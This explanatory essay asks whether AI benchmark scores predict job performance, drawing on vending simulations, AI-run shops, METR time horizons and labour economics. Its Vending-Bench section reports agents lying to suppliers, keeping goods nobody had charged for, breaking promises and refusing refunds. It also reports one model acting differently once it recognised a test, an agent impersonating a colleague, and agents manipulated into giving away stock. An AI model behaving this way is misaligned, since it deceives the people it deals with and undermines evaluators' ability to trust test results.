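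Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7, tested in September 2026, reached $10,537. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra second with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $1,100 for Astra, so the difference may be due to chance.

There is no maximum score to compare these results with. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best AI result. That estimate is not based on people actually playing.

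Claude Fable 5.2, the record holder on the Remote Labor Index, came only 12th, with $9,628. It had realised it was in a test and remembered the paper about the original version, including the reference prices in the sales formula. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it mistook customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it paid 40% more than other agents for the same goods. Andon Labs thought caution explained only part of the result, since Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things. Still, its score is poor evidence of how it would run a machine it believed was real.

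### Profitable lies

A long simulation can also reveal misconduct that a single email would not show. Andon Labs read the agents' reasoning and correspondence for *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 once lied to a new supplier, understating the prices its previous distributor had charged by about a fifth. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests.

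Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The agents are told that only their bank balance matters, so the score does not penalise lying. GPT-6 Astra earned more than all three of these models without lying. In a real business, suppliers might eventually compare what they had been told, and the refused refunds could lead to complaints or lawsuits. A year's balance may therefore overstate how good the dishonest agents are at the job.

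### Simulated colleagues and bigger shops

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024, simulated a small software firm. The firm had shared files, a planning system and a chat system, where other AI models played the agent's colleagues. The best agent completed 24% of the 175 tasks at first, and about 30% in 2025. In one task, an agent could not find the colleague it needed in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Each task came with its own instructions, so the benchmark tested separate tasks in a realistic office, not whether an agent could hold a position over time.

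Newer simulations mostly put the agent in charge of a business, as Chen and colleagues did with their start-up. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of vending operations at several sites, lists other benchmarks that simulate online stores and a supermarket. It argues that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of the newer benchmarks therefore also trace profits and losses to particular actions, so evaluators can tell a bad purchase from an unlucky month.

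### Project Vend

The first well-known trial with real money took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small automated store there for about a month with help from Andon Labs. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system.

Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. During an "identity crisis", Claudius also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer.

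In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers and added more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic changed the set-up throughout, with no clean break between the phases, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better software. The agent was still open to manipulation.

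Journalists at the Wall Street Journal manipulated the agent running a similar vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the business went bankrupt. It had started with $1,000, and Futurism lists a PlayStation 5, wine and live fish among its more unusual purchases. Most vending machine customers don't compete to ruin the business, so the trial is better evidence about resistance to manipulation than about everyday shopkeeping.

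People also did some of the work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with combined sales of over $14,000. The agents made all the business decisions, but Andon Labs' staff could restock the machines and help with orders when an agent asked. The staff charged a fee for this, so the accounts include at least some of the human help as a cost.

### A café in Stockholm

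In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. People make the coffee, but Mona set the menu, hired staff, and handled the ordering, finances and supplier contracts, as Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports.

Mona's mistakes show how much a manager has to know about a particular workplace. In the first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff thought the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to the Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

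Mona also messaged a barista at night, forgot holiday requests and asked the barista to pay for supplies, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* A test of separate tasks would probably miss a forgotten holiday request. Replying politely to the request is easy, but the agent then has to remember it weeks later while planning shifts.

By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, PBS reported. Much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs, so these figures don't show whether the café could cover its running costs. Many new cafés with human managers would also not have earned back their owners' investment after a few weeks.

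### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, also opened in April 2026. Its budget was $100,000, according to *World's first AI store manager*. According to reports from September, the shop was losing money and had hardly any customers, though Schäfer adds in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the staff were content.

In the Vending-Bench simulation, every product has normal daily sales, and an agent that charges a sensible price will find buyers. Luna, by contrast, had to choose goods that people in one neighbourhood would want, with no guarantee that anyone would buy them. An agent could be excellent at bargaining and restocking and still fail at this.

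In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had issued several warnings but had forgotten its own policy on lateness until somebody reminded it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Having a person check a dismissal is sensible, but the reminder matters more for judging Luna's ability, because without it the employee might have kept arriving late for months.

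### Why one business proves so little

The reminder also makes it harder to accept Petersson's claim to Fortune (2026) that AI agents were running real companies without a single human decision-maker. People reviewed Luna's dismissal, and Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had set unacceptable wages. A restocking fee appears in the accounts, but a reminder costs nothing and may not be recorded, so a reader who sees only the final balance can't tell how many mistakes the staff prevented.

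Petersson also doubted that humans could "do much better". That may be true of the office vending machines, but no human manager ran them with the same budget. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) notes that the café is billed as a "controlled experiment", although there is no second café as a control.

Publicity also distorts the results. Many of the café's customers come because an AI runs it, which brings the café sales that an ordinary one would not have. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that the San Francisco shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs. A shop that exists partly to attract attention may be worth keeping open at a loss, so profit is not a clean measure of management in either case.

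### Making case studies comparable

Greg Burnham expects many more trials like the café. In Epoch AI's August 2026 list of questions for benchmarks, he suggested that they might be "repeated case studies rather than traditional benchmarks". Repetition would reduce the effect of luck, such as a good location or a dishonest supplier. But trials with different budgets, software and amounts of human help would still be hard to compare.

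Before the business opens, the testers would need to publish the budget, the length of the trial and the measures of success. They should separate running costs from set-up costs, and count broken promises to staff, customers and suppliers alongside profit. The testers should either leave the model and its software unchanged or record the date of every change. They should also log each time a person helped, what the person did and whether the agent had asked for help. If someone reminded the agent, unasked, that something was late, the reminder would then count as the agent's failure to notice, even if everything turned out well.

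Vending machines would be a good place to start because they are cheap and similar. Suppose model 1 runs a machine at site A while model 2 runs one at site B, and they swap halfway through. If $y_{1A}$ is the weekly profit of model 1 at site A, and so on, the difference between the models is

$$\frac{(y_{1A} - y_{2B}) + (y_{1B} - y_{2A})}{2}$$

A busier location adds the same amount to both models' results, so it cancels out. Replacing one of the models with a human manager would provide the comparison that Petersson's claim lacks. The method assumes that the first manager's decisions don't affect the second's results, so the testers would have to reset the stock and settle any debts at the swap. They could not undo the effect on customers, who might stay away from a machine that had refused them a refund. Repeating the test at several pairs of sites, with different managers going first,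 would show how much this matters.

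## Does success on tasks add up to success at a job?

Watching an AI run a shop for months is slow and expensive, so it would be very useful to calculate its success at a job from its scores on tasks. The calculation depends on how a mistake in one task affects the rest of the job. Suppose an AI gets 95% of its tasks right. If a mistake harms only that task, 95% of the work is good. But if any mistake ruins the whole job, the AI may fail more often than it succeeds.

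### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the fund accountant's month-end close has $n$ steps and is correct only if every step is. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the close is correct with probability $p^n$. With 20 steps, 95% reliability per step gives a correct close 36% of the time, and 99% gives one 82% of the time. That improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps by four percentage points, but it would more than double the number of correct closes.

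The formula is too pessimistic about workers who notice their mistakes. If the AI or a colleague catches and repairs a share $r$ of the errors before they do any harm, the reliability of each step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

An AI with 95% reliability that repairs 80% of its errors therefore behaves like one with 99% reliability, and gets 82% of its closes right. If it repairs only 40% of its errors, it gets 54% right. The lower repair rate may be more realistic when one AI checks another, because similar models tend to miss the same errors.

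The result also changes if the errors are concentrated in some of the funds. Suppose half the funds are simple and the AI never makes a mistake on them, while on the awkward half it gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average is still 95% per step, but it completes 56% of all closes correctly instead of 36%. The failed closes contain more errors each, and all of them are for the awkward funds. If the employer can recognise those funds in advance, it can keep a person on them and leave the rest to the AI.

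Errors can also spread to later steps. The formula assumes that each step starts from correct inputs, but a wrong price in step 3 makes the valuation in step 9 wrong even if the AI does step 9 perfectly. Scores from tasks with clean files would then overstate how well the AI does the whole job. This may partly explain why agents in DeliverBench scored lower on complete deliveries than on the subtasks.

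### What the tester would have to measure

To calculate success at a job, a tester would need to know how often each task comes up in the job and how much harm a failure does. The tester would also need to give the AI its own earlier work as input, record how many errors somebody catches in time, and count the hours spent on repairs. To find out which errors occur together, the tester would have to run the same agent through whole sequences of tasks many times.

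Tasks that go unnoticed need a success rate too. Leaving a step out when multiplying the success rates has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1, so a tester who omits "notice that something is wrong" has assumed that the AI always notices.

A tester who collects all this has turned the task test into something close to a job test. That may still be worth doing for a single process with a known order, such as the month-end close, but the sequences in a whole year of an accountant's work would be too varied to cover.

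### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures how an AI's success rate changes with the length of a task, defined as how long the task takes a person. METR's time horizon for an AI is the task length at which the AI succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation usually hires professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

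$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for two hours.

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, and the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

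The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation for the decline in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of fatal error in every minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Statisticians call this a constant hazard. It again means multiplying the chances of success at each step, with each minute counted as a step. The two curves give different forecasts for GPT-5 even though they agree at 50%.

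| Length of task | METR's logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

The logistic curve is lower than the constant-hazard curve for short tasks and higher for long ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the hazard were constant within each task, because an agent that is good at one kind of work can keep going for a long time.

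METR's results for individual tasks support this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times in a row on only one task in 64.

For a job, this difference matters more than the average. Once an employer knows which tasks the AI always does successfully, it can hand those over. But if the job regularly includes a task the AI always fails, trying again won't help, and somebody else has to do it.

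### Cleaner than real work

METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day of an employee's work. The people whose times it used were new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and later found that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

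A year in a job is also not the same as a 2,000-hour task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are typically more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that someone can understand only if they remember the earlier ones. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are often long for other reasons, which may be why their length predicted so little.

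### Where the measure stands now

By early 2026, the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so there was little left to measure them with. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only five of these 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Some models' horizons changed a lot, mainly because of the new tasks and chance differences between runs. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by more than half.

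A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking the exact number literally. Around the same time, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. METR (2026) explained that, as the tasks ran out, results had become more sensitive to statistical choices. In May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

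The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR found that the horizon doubled about every 131 days for models since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

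Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, AI may not be improving at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

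In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The update also included work that depends on judgement, where AI did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

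Two days before the update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff assigned them (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on this work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

The difference looks even larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons at 80% success, when estimated from METR's tasks, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models. Naam put the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at roughly 12 minutes.

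Naam didn't have direct METR measurements for these models and converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead, so the factor of 33 is uncertain. Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no AI could reach an 80% success rate at any length. Still, these two problems would have to explain a very large gap. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the kinds of work people pay for, so a horizon measured on one kind of work is a poor predictor of the horizon on another.

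### When one task limits the rest

Economists began studying how tasks combine long before AI testers did. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a firm can't make up for one bad step by doing more of the others, so the task that AI does worst can limit the value of the whole job.

The economist Joshua Gans and his colleague Avi Goldfarb applied the idea to automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews documents can think harder about strategy. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

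An example shows how this protects the last human task. Suppose a worker splits 40 hours equally among five tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the five qualities multiply. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 10 hours instead of 8 on each of the others. Each of those four qualities rises by 25%, so their product becomes 2.44 times as large. The machine is worth using even if it does its task only 41% as well as the worker did.

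When only one task remains, the worker spends all 40 hours on it and does it five times as well as before. A machine would have to do it even better to improve the result. In reality, the fortieth hour adds less than the first, so both effects are weaker than in the example, but they don't reverse. An AI that matches the worker's old performance on a task may not match what a person can do with nothing else to work on.

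There is also a limit on quantity. If AI takes over a share $s$ of a worker's time and the rest stays human, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

With $s = 0.8$, the maximum is five, even if the AI does its share instantly and for free. If the worker needs another 5% of the original time to check the AI's work, the maximum drops to four. The worker can use each freed hour either to produce more or to do the remaining work better.

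Employment can still fall despite this limit. If each worker produces five times as much and customers want no more than before, the firm needs only a fifth of its staff. Gans points out that lower prices and better quality may bring in more customers, though how many depends on the market.

### Employers can redraw the job

An employer has no reason to keep work divided into the same jobs when it adopts AI, but a test that copies the accountant's whole job assumes that it would. Suppose ten accountants each spend 80% of their time on prices and reports and 20% talking to clients. The firm could give all the prices and reports to an AI and have two people talk to all the clients. The AI would fail any test of the accountant's whole job because it can't handle the clients, but the firm would still have cut eight of the ten positions.

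This is a serious problem for job tests, and making them more realistic doesn't solve it. A perfect copy of the old job would show whether an AI could do it, but the firm may not plan to keep that job. Gans similarly argues that economic studies can miss much of the effect on workers if they hold the boundaries of occupations fixed, because firms may merge the remaining work into broader roles or split it among specialists. A hospital whose AI reads scans, for example, would have to decide who looks after the AI.

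The objection also applies to task lists, since they usually describe the old job. When a firm reorganizes the work, it creates new tasks, such as checking the AI's reports and explaining them to the two people who now talk to clients.

### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how firms might do this. It treats production as a sequence of small steps. A person can do a step alone or check an AI's work on it. The AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain, and show a person only the final result.

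One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The AI might do the three middle steps, with the data scientist checking only the draft. Adding a step to the AI's chain makes the whole chain more likely to fail but doesn't require another check.

If a check takes $c$ minutes, the steps succeed independently with probabilities $q_1$ to $q_k$, and the AI starts again after every failure, the person spends on average

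$$\frac{c}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k}$$

minutes on checking. Suppose the draft takes 30 minutes to check, and the AI succeeds at the analysis and the writing 90% of the time each. The average is 37 minutes. Now suppose the data scientist could find the data in 10 minutes, while checking data that the AI had found would take 15. Looked at in isolation, this step should stay with the person. But if the AI finds the right data 95% of the time, adding the step to the chain raises the average only to 39 minutes. The firm saves eight minutes by giving the AI a step that the person does more cheaply.

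Below a success rate of about 79%, the person becomes the better choice again. Small improvements in AI may therefore change nothing for a long time and then lead a firm to hand several steps over to AI at once. Demirer and colleagues expect such jumps, and a forecast that adds up task scores would miss them.

The researchers tested the model by combining O*NET's tasks with ratings of which ones AI could help with and records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. The steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. AI did a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it were scattered, even after the researchers accounted for the number of such steps. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps.

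These results fit the model but don't prove it. The order of the steps came from an AI model rather than from observing workers, and many duties on O*NET's list have no natural order. Another explanation may be that neighbouring steps go to AI because they use the same files or software.

The model also depends on a final check that reveals mistakes from every earlier step. A reader of the finished fund report sees a holding of $26 million, but nothing in the report shows that somebody entered cents as rand. To catch the mistake, the reader has to suspect the figure and go back to the price screen. If the reader does this for every holding, the chain no longer saves the work of the extra checks.

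### Weak and strong bundles

How far a firm can reorganize a job depends on how hard its tasks are to separate. Some economists call a job a weak bundle if the firm can separate its tasks cheaply, and a strong bundle if separating them would destroy much of their value. The difference depends partly on what Demirer and colleagues call the hand-off cost, the time lost whenever work passes from one worker to another.

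Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring, and the comparison shows how much the order of the work matters. A lecturer can have an AI research a topic, draft the slides and think of examples, and can then check everything before the lecture. A tutor also explains things and thinks of examples, but has to fit them to what the student has just misunderstood. Delegating the examples would save little, because the tutor would have to stop and describe the misunderstanding to the AI each time. An AI might one day do the tutor's whole job, but it would probably have to take over everything at once.

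Task scores are most informative about weak bundles, which are jobs whose tasks can be separated. If each task stands alone and someone can easily check the result, an employer can give the AI the tasks it does reliably and reassign the rest. The AI's failure on a test of the whole job is then a poor guide to how many people the employer will keep. Where the tasks form a fixed sequence, the employer also needs to know how often the AI completes the whole sequence, because errors can accumulate faster than the individual scores suggest.

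A test of the whole job is more informative when the job is a strong bundle. An accountant who explains a drop in a fund's value to a client may know the reason because they entered a broker's correction a week earlier. If an AI enters the correction instead, someone has to tell the accountant about it, and that person may not know that the client will ask.

Demirer and colleagues assume that job boundaries and skills stay fixed in the short run, and that firms can change both in the long run. A copy of today's job is a reasonable test for an employer who wants to fill a vacancy next month, but a much weaker basis for predicting whether that job will exist in ten years.

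An employer can test how strong a bundle is by trying to split it. In the firm with ten accountants, the AI could prepare the reports for a few funds while one person dealt with those funds' clients. Suppose that, for each accountant replaced, that person needed an extra 10% of a working week to learn what had happened in the funds. At that rate, the whole firm would need three people to deal with clients instead of two. If clients kept asking questions that only the person who did the books could answer, the firm would have good reason to test the AI on the whole job before dividing it.

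## How much of real work, and of its rare situations, can a test cover?

A test of an AI, whether on single tasks or on a whole job, can cover only a small part of what happens at work. Researchers have measured how small that part is for the tasks on official lists. Nobody can measure it for rare situations that no list includes, but two simple statistical rules help estimate how much a test may have missed.

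### From job families to single tasks

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 test items, with 1,016 US occupations. The researchers used O*NET to sort work by field, from 23 broad job families down to single tasks, and by activity, with 41 kinds such as "getting information". An AI model tagged test items with every field and activity they involved. To save money, the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks until further items stopped adding new categories, which left 10,288 items. Two people checked the tags on 90 of these items and agreed with the model about nine times in ten.

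Together, the benchmarks reached 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the activities. These percentages match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so they appear to count broad categories. One test item seems to be enough to cover a category, and adding more of the same kind doesn't raise the percentages. GDPval's 220 public tasks reach 58.5% of the activities, while the 12,251 items in WebShop, a simulated online store, reach 12.2%.

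The items are also spread very unevenly across fields. Most are from computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment, and they mainly involve programming. Management gets 1.4% of the items and law 0.3%, although 88% of the work in management and 70% in law is digital. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but hardly appears in the items. Wang and colleagues think much of this imbalance is due to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and a program can check the answers. They acknowledge that better programming may speed up work in other fields, since people in those fields use software too. But a programming test can't show whether an AI could handle a manager's vague objectives.

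In October 2026, Mercor published a more detailed count. It chose 29 benchmarks and treated an O*NET task as covered only if at least five test prompts matched it. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Those 208 occupations average four or five covered tasks each, and a typical occupation has about 20 tasks. The benchmarks cover lawyers' work heavily but include very little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

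That figure is probably too high. Mercor left out many benchmarks, including those that leading models have already mastered, and warns that any incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. Much of the uncovered work is also physical, which tests of computer-using agents aren't expected to include. Wang and colleagues found 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve using a computer. Even if these included all 924 of Mercor's covered tasks, the benchmarks would cover only about a sixth of the computer tasks.

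Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It supplies human experts to AI developers and runs its own benchmarks, so customers who see which work is untested might buy more from it. But Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found large gaps.

Coverage falls as the categories become narrower. Benchmarks cover more than half of job families, less than a quarter of occupations and about a twentieth of tasks. These figures come from two studies that used different benchmarks and rules, so the exact rate of decline means little. A single task can also arise in many situations, and a test that covers the task may include only one or two of them.

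### Breadth or value

Some testers don't want broad coverage. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI and chip industries, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET. They argue that AI affects some fields far more than others and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models, so anyone tracking those models should test them where they will matter most.

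SemiAnalysis's benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, so the benchmark can still measure a lot of further progress.

This is a good argument for anyone comparing the strongest models, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what will happen to court clerks. The choice of fields is a forecast of where AI will be valuable, and a test of only those fields can't show that the forecast was wrong. GDPx also has only about 19 tasks per field, too few to include many of the unusual cases in a field like law.

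Mercor's data suggest that testers already favor economically valuable work to some extent. A task is more likely to be covered if AI could help with it and if total pay in its occupation is high. Wang and colleagues, however, found that benchmarks neglect valuable fields such as management. The two findings are compatible because Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which removed much of the surplus of programming benchmarks.

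### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose an AI prepares 100 fund reports in a test and makes no mistakes. An AI that makes mistakes in 3% of reports would get all 100 right in about one test out of 20, because $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. A perfect score therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 3%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If $p$ is the true failure rate, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

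$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An administrator that sends out 500 reports a month would send 15 faulty ones at a failure rate of 3%. To lower the limit to one a month, the tester would need about 1,500 reports without a mistake.

The rule assumes the trials are independent and that the tester picked them at random from real work. If the 100 trials are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, a perfect score is much weaker evidence, since the AI might always fail on a task that isn't among the 20. If somebody removed the awkward reports before the test, the 3% limit applies only to the remaining reports.

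A random sample will also miss most situations that are individually rare. If a situation occurs in one report out of 1,000, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including it. The tester would need about 3,000 reports to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100,000 to see the AI deal with it 100 times.

One such situation might not matter much, but a long tail contains many. If there were 1,000 different oddities, such as a share priced in cents or a market that closed early, and each affected one in every 5,000 reports with no overlap, together they would affect a fifth of all reports. A sample of 100 reports would contain about 20 odd ones, nearly all odd in different ways. The tester would learn that odd reports are common, but would see how the AI handles only about 2% of the oddities.

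### Estimating what nobody has seen

A firm can estimate how often new kinds of situation will come up, even though it can't know what they will be. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose an accountant keeps a log of 200 episodes of work and sorts them by kind. Some kinds appear dozens of times, but 60 of the episodes are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next episode will be of a new kind is then about

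$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{60}{200} = 30\%$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $N_1$ is the number that are the only one of their kind.

This works because we can treat any episode in the log as if it had only just happened. It would have been new to the accountant if no other episode in the log were of the same kind, which is true of 60 of the 200 episodes. The next real episode is in much the same position, so it has about a 30% chance of being new.

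With only 200 episodes, chance could easily move the estimate by several percentage points. How the accountant sorts the episodes may matter more. If all price checks count as one kind, very few episodes will be unique, but if each share on each date counts as its own kind, every episode will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. A sensible rule is to group episodes that can be handled with the same steps. The estimate also assumes that future work will resemble the work in the log, so it will be too low if the firm takes on unfamiliar clients or a new law changes the reports.

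An episode that is new to the log may still be familiar to the AI, which could have seen thousands like it in training, and an AI may also cope with situations missing from its training. So a 30% chance of something new doesn't imply a 30% failure rate. But suppose the AI fails on 3% of familiar episodes and 20% of new ones. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.7 \times 3\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 8.1\%$$

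and about three-quarters of its failures come from new episodes. A test built only from the familiar kinds would put the failure rate at 3%.

### What 271 million miles can prove

Driving offers much better data on rare failures than office work does. Companies record every mile their driverless cars travel, and US rules require them to report crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars are as safe as human drivers.

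Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and a tester then has to estimate the rate. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, an estimate accurate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths, and the same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. Safer cars would need even more miles because their fatal crashes would be rarer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury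 rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went into service.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes an adjustment for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The difference amounts to hundreds of crashes, too many to be due to chance.

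Waymo's record is less informative about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance, and the difference between three deaths and one could easily be due to chance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a reliable comparison.

Waymo argues that its record also shows its cars can deal with unusual situations. A large fleet regularly meets drivers who run red lights and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, and it could not have so few crashes if it handled many of these badly. This argument is convincing for hazards that often cause crashes on city streets. But the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only roads mapped beforehand.

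The cars can also ask a person at a remote centre for information in difficult or uncommon situations. The safety record therefore describes the cars and their human helpers together, much as the accounts of Andon Labs' shop and café include work by its staff.

### Three cars in one construction zone

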